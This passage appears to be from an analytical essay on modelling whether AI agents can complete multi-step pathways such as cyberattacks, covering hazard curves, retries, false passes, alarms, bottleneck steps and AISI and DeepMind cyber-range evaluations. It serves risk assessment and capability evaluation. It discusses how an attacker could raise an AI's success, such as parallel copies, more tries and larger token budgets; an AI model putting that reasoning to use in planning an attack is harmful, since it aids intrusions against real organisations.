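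Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the falling curve doesn't show that the hazard falls within any single task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an AI has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one.

| Task length | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved | Apparent risk in the last hour |
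|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |

The risk seems to fall from 30% to 19%, although it is constant within each task. Hard tasks account for fewer and fewer of the successes, so the average increasingly reflects the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the point. If β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly. More generally, if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull pattern with shape k, and difficulty varies between tasks in the same way at every length, a curve with slope β can arise from any k of at least β. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising if β is 0.8, and constant or rising if β is 1. METR's curves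 have a β in about that range, so however precisely METR measures them, they can't show which pattern the hazard follows. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, and fitting a Weibull curve to the results, as Hamilton had done, gave a k of 0.53.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao showed that running the same task more than once can supply the missing information. If the hazard is constant, attempting a one-hour task twice carries the same risk of failure as attempting a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. The share of one-hour tasks that an AI solves twice in two runs should therefore equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves in one run. In general, the two shares match when the single-run task is 2^(1/k) times as long. A factor below two points to a rising hazard, and a factor above two points to a falling hazard.

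Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's records of individual runs. In the older release, the factor for GPT-5 was about 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.09 to 1.45. The five most capable models in that release all had intervals entirely below two. No model in either release had an interval entirely above two, so Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls.

The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than those intervals suggest. Two runs may agree because METR launched them together and both hit the same technical fault, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, and the figures for GPT-5 come from that comparison. In the newer release, only five of the ten most capable models had enough runs from different batches, and three of those five had intervals below two. When Zhao used only tasks with measured, not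 estimated, human times, none of the ten models had an interval that ruled out a constant hazard.

The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR's choice of which tasks to repeat did not distort that mix. Above all, interpreting the result as a change during a task means assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. METR never tested a task at two lengths, so the same results could arise if long tasks were disproportionately hard for AI from the start.

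Whether dividing a step helps depends on whether the hazard rises or falls during a run. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour version of C, and that it could do C either in one 30-hour run or in three 10-hour runs, each starting fresh from the previous run's result. If the hazard rises, with k at 2, dividing C raises the chance of success from 68% to 88%. If the hazard falls, with k at 0.6, dividing C lowers the chance from 56% to 40%. In the half-life model, where the hazard is constant, the chance is 59% either way.

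### Experiments that vary the length of a task

A more direct approach is to give an AI the same kind of work at several lengths. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In each turn, the model looked up one word's number and added it to a running total. Since the instructions supplied the plan and the knowledge, a model could fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the steps.

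If every step has the same chance p of success and the AI cannot recover from errors, its horizon, meaning the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance, is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Small gains in reliability can therefore produce large gains in horizon. For example, raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from about 69 steps to 138. In practice, accuracy did not stay constant. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

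Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the history was correct but still deteriorated when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

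Deterioration after a mistake doesn't contradict the half-life model if the first mistake ruins the task. For very large models with a correct history, a constant risk was a fair approximation up to turn 100. Errors reduced the chance of recovery, which matters in a pathway where the AI could still notice a mistake and fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N, the chance that all N steps are correct, only as a baseline, because recovery can make the real chance of success higher. But in one set of repeated runs that it cites, an unusual action made a further deviation at the next action 22.7 percentage points more likely.

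Other experiments found sharp drops that a constant risk can't explain. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat one simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next in the alphabet. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. A constant error rate didn't fit any of the 19 curves, including those for GPT-5. But Hou and colleagues didn't let the models run programs. An AI agent doing real work could write a short program to replace the letters, so the collapse may be weak evidence about steps where such tools help.

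*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task. A constant risk per step fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. That average seems to include steps taken after an error, so part of the fall may come from failure to recover rather than a growing risk of a first error.

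One of Mittal's tasks required the AI to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. From that rate, the half-life model predicts 76% success with 16 links, but Qwen succeeded in 13% of those runs. The reported rates suggest only about 15 runs at each length, but the gap is still too large to put down to chance.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard itself on a 400-step bookkeeping task given to a small model, Qwen3-8B, counting only the first error of each type. After step 200, the risk of an error in recognizing duplicate records rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step. The risk of an error in processing the current record stayed roughly level, and the model never lost count of the records. The increase came from missed duplicates of much older records and from new records wrongly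 reported as duplicates. The model missed no more duplicates than before when the gap between a record and its duplicate was one it had also met earlier in the run. The hazard can rise for one part of the work while staying flat for another, and Serval notes that a success curve alone can't reveal this.

The kind of work also affects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44. In document processing it started lower but barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

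An assessor can allow for such differences by giving each step its own horizon. The half-life formula then becomes

chance of finishing = 2^(−(d₁/h₁ + d₂/h₂ + …))

where d is each step's time and h is the AI's horizon for that kind of work. If the AI's horizon were only 10 hours for work like C and 40 hours for everything else, its chance on the eight-step example would fall from 29% to 6%. Most of these experiments used models far weaker than today's best, and their tasks were artificial. They are better evidence that no single curve fits all work than for any particular curve.

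### Estimating each step's chance directly

An assessor can also skip the conversion from hours and estimate a probability for each step. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, does this in its models of cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which multiplies the chances for all the necessary steps in a route:

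chance of completing a route = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance of succeeding at the second step given success at the first, and so on. The product is then exact, even if the steps are related. Using the average chance for each step can give a very different answer. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of seven steps and the other half have a 30% chance. The average is 60% per step, and multiplying seven of these together gives 3%. But about 24% of attackers would finish, because nearly all of those who pass the first few steps are from the 90% group, so the average chance at the later steps is close to 90%.

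Murray and colleagues estimate these chances by showing experts a task from a standard test of AI and asking them to suppose it is the hardest that an AI can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely an attacker with that AI is to complete each step. They give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, discuss their answers, and revise them. A simulation then combines their answers into a range for the whole attack. This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one attack scenario.

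Direct estimates can cover things that step times miss, such as how well the target defends itself, the skill of the person doing F, or a step that an AI can't do, whatever its length. Deciding how finely to divide the pathway is still a problem, however. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but if there are too many, experts may each imagine a different way of doing a step, and the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that are useful but unnecessary, and avoid counting the same cause of failure twice.

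Small errors in the step estimates also compound. If the true chance at each of seven steps is 90%, the chance of finishing is 48%, but cautious experts who say 80% for each step would put it at 21%. This kind of bias might explain part of the sevenfold gap that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found between estimates for separate phases and evidence on complete attacks.

There is little real-world evidence to check the estimates against. Murray and colleagues tested whether one expert reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That shows he could spot implausible figures, but not that the other nine were accurate. SaferAI also used language models to play the part of experts. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the models' probabilities closely followed those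 of human experts in the one scenario where both gave estimates. But both sets of estimates could contain the same mistakes, and the report advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

For the eight-step example, it would make sense to use direct evidence where it exists and the half-life model elsewhere. Suppose realistic tests showed that the AI succeeds at C 90% of the time. The model gives a 48% chance of completing the other six AI steps, which take 42 hours, so the chance of completing all seven would be about 43% instead of 29%. C is the best step to test first because, at 30 hours, it accounts for the largest share of the predicted risk of failure.

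## Retries and what they do to the totals

In the eight-step example, the AI has a 29% chance of finishing if it gets only one try at each step. An AI that can notice a failure and try again is much more likely to finish, although it does more work. A retry here means a new attempt after the AI has finished a step badly or given up on it. AIs also fix many of their mistakes within a single attempt, and their time horizons already reflect that.

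### Formulas for retries

Suppose a step takes d hours, each try succeeds with chance p, and the result of one try doesn't affect the next. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of success within n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With no limit on tries, the AI needs 1/p of them on average. If each failed try costs the full step time, then

expected hours = d / p

The table applies these formulas to the AI's steps. The chances for one try come from the half-life model with a 40-hour horizon.

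| Step | Step time (hours) | Success in one try | Success within three tries | Expected hours, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 84% | 99.6% | 12 |
| B | 6 | 90% | 99.9% | 7 |
| C | 30 | 59% | 93% | 50 |
| D | 4 | 93% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| E | 12 | 81% | 99.3% | 15 |
| G | 8 | 87% | 99.8% | 9 |
| H | 2 | 97% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| **All seven** | **72** | **29%** | **92%** | **99** |

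Allowing two tries per step raises the AI's chance of finishing from 29% to 76%, and allowing three raises it to about 92%. With unlimited tries, the AI always finishes, taking about 99 hours of work on average, compared with 72 if nothing goes wrong. Step C accounts for about 20 of the 27 extra hours.

Retries add far more time if any failure sends the AI back to the start. The 72 hours then amount to one long step with a 29% chance of success, so the AI needs about 3.5 full runs on average, or 251 hours. Three full runs would give it only a 64% chance of finishing, and it would need eight to match the chance it has with three tries per step.

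These figures assume that the AI discovers a failure only at the end of a try. If every failure stopped the work at once, the half-life model would give

expected hours = (h / ln 2) × (2^(d/h) − 1)

where h is the 50% horizon. Retrying single steps would then take about 85 hours in total instead of 99, and restarting the whole pathway would take 143 instead of 251.

Retries raise two of the three totals. If the person succeeds at F the first time, expected total labor rises from 112 hours to 139. With the AI at human speed, the average finish moves from hour 62 to about hour 88. The longest unattended stretch stays the same because a new attempt doesn't build on the failed one.

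An attacker can avoid some of the delay by having several copies of the AI try C at once. Three copies would finish in 30 hours, but they would do 90 hours of work, compared with an average of 47 if one copy made up to three tries in turn. If the AI works ten times faster than a person, even one copy has time for about twelve tries at C before the person finishes F, so retries hardly affect when the pathway is finished.

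### False passes

The AI can retry a step only if it, a person or an automatic test notices the failure. A check that accepts a wrong result ends the retries too early. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the highest success rate that unlimited tries can reach with an imperfect check:

highest chance of success = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

T is the chance that the check accepts a correct result, and F is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose the check on C accepts every correct result (T = 1) but also 20% of wrong ones (F = 0.2). Then even with unlimited tries, the chance of success at C can't exceed 88%. If the checks on all seven steps were equally unreliable, the AI's chance of finishing would be at most 75%, which is lower than with three tries and perfect checks.

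False-pass rates of this size occur in practice. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) let two small models try again whenever their answers failed a set of public checks. Of the answers that passed, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests. The public checks rejected no correct answers, so their only errors were passing wrong ones, which ended retries too soon.

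In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry short programming problems until a solution passed the ordinary tests, then checked that solution against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more false passes, meaning wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests. Some weak models could not match a single try by GPT-4o, however many tries they had. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many tries tend to be hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Proof checkers are an exception, because any proof they accept is correct.

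Those models are old and the problems were short, but the limit applies to any AI with an imperfect check. In a pathway, a false pass may also be discovered later. If E fails because C's result was wrong, the AI can go back to C if it can trace the fault, but it would still lose the 12 hours it spent on E.

Repeating the same check doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing the check, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because the answers with a 75% chance pass nearly every vote. For an AI that is right 40% of the time, the majority vote lowers the highest possible success rate from 56% to 50%. Adding a different kind of check would probably be more useful than repeating the first.

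### Alarms and used-up materials

The formulas also assume that a failed try leaves everything as it was. That is usually true in tests of AI. In *ThunderSync* (2026), for example, each new attempt resets the test environment and the AI's history. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it.

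In a real network intrusion, a failed try could alert the defenders. If each failed try has a chance a of ending the whole attempt, then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)a)

This matches the formula for false passes when the check accepts every correct result. An alarm risk of 20% per failed try would therefore limit the chance of completing C to 88%, and of completing all seven steps to 75%, even with perfect checks. An alarm might instead make the defenders more careful without stopping the attack, which would lower p for every later try.

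Materials that the attacker can't replace limit the number of tries. If step C allows only one try, the AI's chance of finishing is about 59%, however many tries it has at the other steps. With enough material for two tries at C, the chance would rise to about 84%. An assessor should therefore estimate how many tries each step allows, as well as how long each try takes.

### Why repeated tries often give the same result

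The largest error in the retry formulas is probably assuming that tries are independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's records of the same AI attempting the same task several times. If an AI's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

Much of the difference could arise because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5's results suggest this, since on many tasks near its horizon it either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. Shared technical faults could also make the results of different runs agree. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement between runs launched together, but the test would usually have missed a small effect.

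The effect on C could be large. Suppose that, among 30-hour tasks like C, the AI always solves 50%, never solves 32%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 18% on each try. Its average success rate is still 59%.

| Tries at C | Success if tries are independent | Success if tasks differ in this way |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 59% |
| Three | 93% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 68% |

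If C were the only step affected, three tries per step would give the AI about a 65% chance of finishing instead of 92%. Failing C once would also be a strong sign that it was one of the tasks the AI can't do, so the chance of success on the second try would be only 11%.

An experiment with a weak model shows the same problem. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), the model answered about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly on its first try. A detector flagged 540 answers as probably wrong, and 473 of them were. Retrying fixed 58 of those, or 12%. It also replaced 50 of the 67 correct answers flagged by mistake with wrong ones, so the net gain was eight questions. The questions the model got wrong were presumably harder for it than average, and detecting the errors didn't make it able to answer them.

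How much retries help also depends on the AI and the work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but every time on only 18%, so retries could help it a lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes were repeatable. On 45 data-analysis tasks in *CausalDS* (2026), Astra's success barely depended on how many attempts it had, while two weaker models varied widely. More consistent models may therefore need retries less and benefit less from them.

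If an assessor can test an AI on a step several times, there is no need to assume a success rate from the step's length. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard estimate. If the AI succeeds in c of N test runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for three tries is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Assessors should calculate this separately for each task before taking any average. Averaging the success rates first would hide the difference between tasks that an AI sometimes solves and tasks that it never does.

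A retry is more useful if something changes, such as the approach, the instructions or the model. AIs have become better at making such changes themselves. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, while o1, a later model, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, so a model that can change its approach may still not use all its tries. The two sets of failures aren't fully comparable, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and failed on harder ones.

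### Software tasks with cheap checks

Retries are most effective when the AI can check its work cheaply and undo its mistakes. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post on large software projects, Ryan Greenblatt considered software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check and which don't require new ideas. He estimated that AIs' 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's. He had expected a factor of four, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He put the horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years of human work, if the AI's budget was roughly what a person would cost.

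Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write tests and then keep using them to improve its program. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests reveal many of them, so it can correct the program. Several AIs can also write tests independently, so a mistake in one set is less likely to ruin the project. Models are also easier to train on tasks that take little effort to check.

Under the half-life model, this kind of loop could greatly reduce the total work. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would need about 840 million hours on average to complete an 800-hour project if any failure meant starting again, but about 814 hours if it could check and retry each hour of work separately. No real project divides so neatly or has perfect tests, but a loop can come much closer to the second case than the first. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AIs that make large errors and badly misunderstand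 their situation, yet often complete months of checkable work because they can keep making progress and testing whether they have succeeded.

Direct evidence comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR in which AIs rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, including tests the AI never saw while working. Epoch AI can't rule out that models benefited from seeing the original programs during training. However, AIs rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorized.

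The benchmark also shows that a testing loop doesn't guarantee success. When The Decoder reported the results, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. A commenter objected to this gap, pointing out that if the projects consisted of many independent steps with the same small risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times the 90% horizon. The commenter suggested that some projects contain a part that needs an original idea or good judgment and that the AI can't get past. Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks probably had a part that AIs tend to find hard. In that case, retries would do little for those projects, even if they worked well on the others.

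Another objection was to Greenblatt's estimate that a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude represented about a year of human work. (A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run.) One commenter thought it represented more than a month but less than a year, partly because the programs the compiler produced ran so slowly.

Greenblatt's own trials suggest that the advantage shrinks quickly on other work. On two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He spent an hour or two on initial guidance and sometimes had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going. On a research task to improve something already well optimized, the AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which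 to pursue. He also expects testing loops to help less when each check takes a lot of resources or the parts of a program can't be improved separately.

If all seven AI steps in the example were software tasks that were easy to check, and Greenblatt's factor of 20 still applied, a 40-hour horizon would become 800 hours. Under the half-life model, the AI would then have a 94% chance of finishing. An assessor shouldn't also allow three tries per step, because the longer horizon already accounts for retries within the loop. They also shouldn't use the longer horizon for a step where a mistake could trigger an alarm or use up materials.

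### Failed human attempts

Comparing the AI's 99 expected hours with the 72 hours of step times makes the AI look less efficient than it is. The step times include only people's successful attempts, but people fail too. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 timed human attempts, or 51%, in METR's longer task collections. An appendix gives the total for the larger collection as about 460 attempts, which would make the success rate 62%. For the longest tasks, the success rate was often below 50%.

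The retry formula also applies to people. If a person had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the seven steps, and each failure took the full step time, the expected labor would be 72/0.6 = 120 hours, more than the AI's 99. The real difference is hard to estimate, because METR's contractors often gave up early, and an attacker with more at stake might persist longer. METR considered treating each abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it, which would lengthen its task times.

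The 112-hour total for the eight-step example is therefore the labor needed if nobody fails. To estimate the labor an all-human attempt would really take, an assessor should add the hours people would lose to failures. But when comparing the total with a time horizon, the assessor should leave the step times as they are, because METR also calculated its horizons from successful human attempts.

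## Bottleneck steps and what full runs have shown

Step D takes a skilled human only 4 hours, so the half-life model gives the AI a 93% chance of completing it in one try. If tests showed that the real chance was 2%, the AI's chance of completing D within three tries would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, and its chance of completing all seven of its steps would fall from about 92% to about 5%. The three totals would stay the same, because they depend only on the step times, the order of the steps and the reviews.

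D would then be the bottleneck step, the one that most limits the chance of finishing. It is the second-shortest step and isn't on the critical path. The table shows how little can be learned about D from the totals. The chances cover only the AI's steps, with three tries at each. The longest unattended stretch assumes a review after every step.

| Version of the pathway | Total labor (hours) | Critical path (hours) | Longest unattended stretch (hours) | Chance of finishing |
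|---|---|---|---|---|
| D succeeds in 93% of tries | 112 | 62 | 30 | 92% |
| D succeeds in 2% of tries | 112 | 62 | 30 | 5% |
| D at 2%, and C takes 15 hours instead of 30 | 97 | 50 | 15 | 6% |
| A 40-hour alternative replaces D | 148 | 78 | 40 | 81% |

Halving C, the AI's longest step, shortens all three totals but hardly makes the pathway more feasible. The 40-hour alternative lengthens all three, but the AI has a 50% chance of completing it on each try, so the pathway becomes far more feasible. Ranking these four versions by any of the totals would put the one with the alternative last, although it is the second most likely to succeed.

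A measured success rate can go on the same scale as the step times. Rearranging the half-life formula gives

equivalent hours = h × log₂(1/p)

where h is the AI's 50% horizon and p is its chance of success in one try. With a 40-hour horizon, a 2% chance makes D equivalent to a step of about 226 hours. That is more than three times as long as all the AI's other steps together.

Whether more tries would help depends on what the 2% means. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the AI needs 50 tries on average, or 200 hours of work. At human speed, it has time for six tries before it delays the finish. At ten times human speed, it could make 93 tries while the person works on F, which would give it an 85% chance of completing D. But if 2% is the share of pathways in which D is a problem the AI can solve, its chance is still 2% after 93 tries.

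A short series of tests can't distinguish an impossible step from one that rarely succeeds. An AI with a 2% chance of success per try would fail 30 times in a row more than half the time. Even a true success rate of 9% is compatible with 30 straight failures at the usual 95% confidence level. An assessor who sees no successes should be cautious about concluding that a step is impossible, especially if a real attacker could try hundreds of times.

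A defender would gain nothing from a short delay to D, but cutting the AI's chance of success per try at the bottleneck from 2% to 1% would roughly halve its chance of completing the pathway.

### Traps in long tasks

A trap is a part of a task that an AI can't get past, however easy the rest is. For example, the part may require an original idea or good judgment. Traps would explain why AIs complete some software projects that would take people years but fail on others that would take a few days.

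A simple model shows how traps could produce that pattern. Suppose the AI fails every task that contains a trap and completes all the others. One in ten one-hour tasks contains a trap, and the share rises by ten percentage points each time tasks become ten times longer. The AI then completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 80% of ten-hour tasks and 70% of 100-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 50% at 10,000 hours, or five work-years, so the 50% horizon is 10,000 times as long as the 90% horizon. In the half-life model, it would be only about 6.6 times as long.

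In this scenario, total hours are a weak predictor of whether the AI will finish. The AI has a 60% chance of finishing a 1,000-hour pathway and a 70% chance of finishing a 100-hour one, so an assessor needs to know whether the particular pathway contains a trap. Retries don't help with a trap, and dividing the work helps only if it isolates the hard part so that a person can do it.

Real tasks are less clear-cut because nearly all work takes some judgment, so a trap differs from an ordinary difficult step only in degree. A trap for one AI model may also be routine for the next. Still, longer tasks are more likely to fail, both because they have more opportunities for a slip and because they are more likely to contain something hard. Both factors are present in METR's tasks. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer to run).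 An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing specialized code for graphics chips. The second has many more steps, but it also requires knowledge and ideas that no number of three-second questions would test.

If slips cause most failures in a pathway, better checking and more tries will raise the AI's chance of finishing, and human hours are a reasonable guide to the risk. If traps cause most failures, that chance can stay near zero through several generations of models, then rise suddenly when a new model can do the hard part.

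### How Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks

In network intrusion, the most systematic search for bottlenecks comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that is significantly hard for the attacker and so gives defenders a better chance to disrupt it. The team began with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and selected seven typical kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. They compare this selection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Tracking the cost of the same attacks over time would show where AI was making them cheaper.

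Rodriguez and colleagues combined two sources to find the bottlenecks. One was a collection of incident data from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, with detailed reconstructions and timelines of real attacks. The other was a study in which experts estimated how demanding each phase of historical cases was relative to the others, in time, effort, knowledge and difficulty of repeating it on a larger scale. They then proposed tests for each bottleneck to measure how much an AI reduces these demands. A test could record how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, or whether it can repeat the work on many targets.

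The early results are now mostly of historical interest. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges from an outside company, which had kept them private so that the answers wouldn't appear in models' training data.

| Difficulty | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The overall rate of 22% would have been a poor guide to whether a model could complete an attack. If a pathway needed one easy, one medium and one hard step, and these shares were the model's chances, the model would have completed it about 0.6% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They also thought evaluators had focused too much on exploiting software flaws, since models showed significant potential in less-studied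 phases such as gathering information about a target, avoiding detection and keeping access.

This method selects steps by how long they take people, but an AI may get stuck on different ones. A phase that takes an expert months, such as finding an unknown flaw in software, is a natural candidate for testing, while D, at 4 hours, probably wouldn't be. Incident data have a similar limitation, because they record where human attackers spent their time. The targeted tests could reveal a step that is quick for people and hard for AI, but only if someone chose to test it. A few quick tries at every step would be a sensible addition, even if most steps turned out to be easy.

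### Full attacks on simulated networks

Another way to find what limits an AI is to let it attempt the whole pathway and see where it stops. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes such a test from April 2026. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from gathering information to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

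AISI reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few runs, the true success rates are very uncertain. Six successes in ten are compatible with a rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%, so these results alone don't prove that the later version was better.

The other range available at the time, "Cooling Tower", gives clearer evidence of improvement. It focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack industrial controls. Anyone who had expected the specialized industrial steps to be the bottleneck would have been wrong about what stopped this model. The later version finished 3 of 10 runs, though the pathway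 and its step times hadn't changed.

These results are surprisingly low compared with the models' scores on separate tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The steps in "The Last Ones" average less than 40 minutes of human time, and the whole range takes about 20 hours. If the AI has a 60% chance of finishing 20 hours of work, the half-life model gives it a horizon of about 27 hours and an 81% chance of solving an eight-hour task. Its chance of solving six such tasks once each would then be at most 29%, and its chance of doing so repeatedly would be much smaller. The range was probably harder for the model than its human hours suggest, though most of the discrepancy would disappear if the true success rate were near the top of its uncertainty interval.

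The ranges were harder than the separate tasks, even though AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on them, 40 times its cap on the tasks. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Some of the unfinished runs may therefore have ended because the budget ran out, rather than because the model met a step it couldn't do. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get past the same point.

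### One hard step or many small risks?

A low completion rate alone doesn't show that there is a bottleneck. If an AI had a 96.3% chance of completing each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", it would finish 30% of its runs. Raising the chance at each step to 98.4% would double that to 60%. A doubling could therefore come from a small improvement at every step just as well as from a large improvement at one.

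Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and finished three, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of failure and each run had ended at its first failure, the unfinished runs would have averaged about 12. The harder steps may come later in the range, or the token limit may have stopped some runs that were going well. With only seven unfinished runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

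The same ambiguity appears in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 comparison of downloadable models with those that only their developers control. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI notes that such records can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and carry out a long series of steps.

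GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, an older model. Two AIs with nearly the same results on single tasks can therefore get very different distances through a chain of steps, although AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

An assessor could separate the two explanations by starting some runs partway through. For GLM-5.2, the assessor would supply a correct result for step 11 and start a fresh run at step 12. If the model still failed, the step itself would be the likely obstacle. If it usually succeeded, the difficulty would come from the effects of a long run, such as useful information becoming hard to find among earlier work. The same test on the eight-step example would need only a correct result for B and a few tries at D.

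Researchers can also find out what is holding an AI back by giving it more information. *RangeFactory* (2026) built a much larger collection of 1,148 simulated networks by placing each of 287 chains of attack steps in four network settings. The researchers varied how much they told the model about the task, but never supplied ready-made attack code or instructions. Each model had one attempt at each network under each of these conditions, limited to one hour and 300 turns.

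| Information about the task | Complete attacks by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Least | 15.4% |
| Intermediate | 20.1% |
| Most | 55.7% |

The chains were the same in all three conditions, so the number of steps can't explain why success more than tripled. Kimi K3 could apparently carry out many attacks once it knew enough about the task, and its main difficulty was working out what it hadn't been told. A person would presumably also need fewer hours with more information. An assessor should check that step times and AI tests assume the same starting knowledge. Otherwise they might compare a 20-hour estimate from an expert who knew where to look with the success rate of an AI that didn't.

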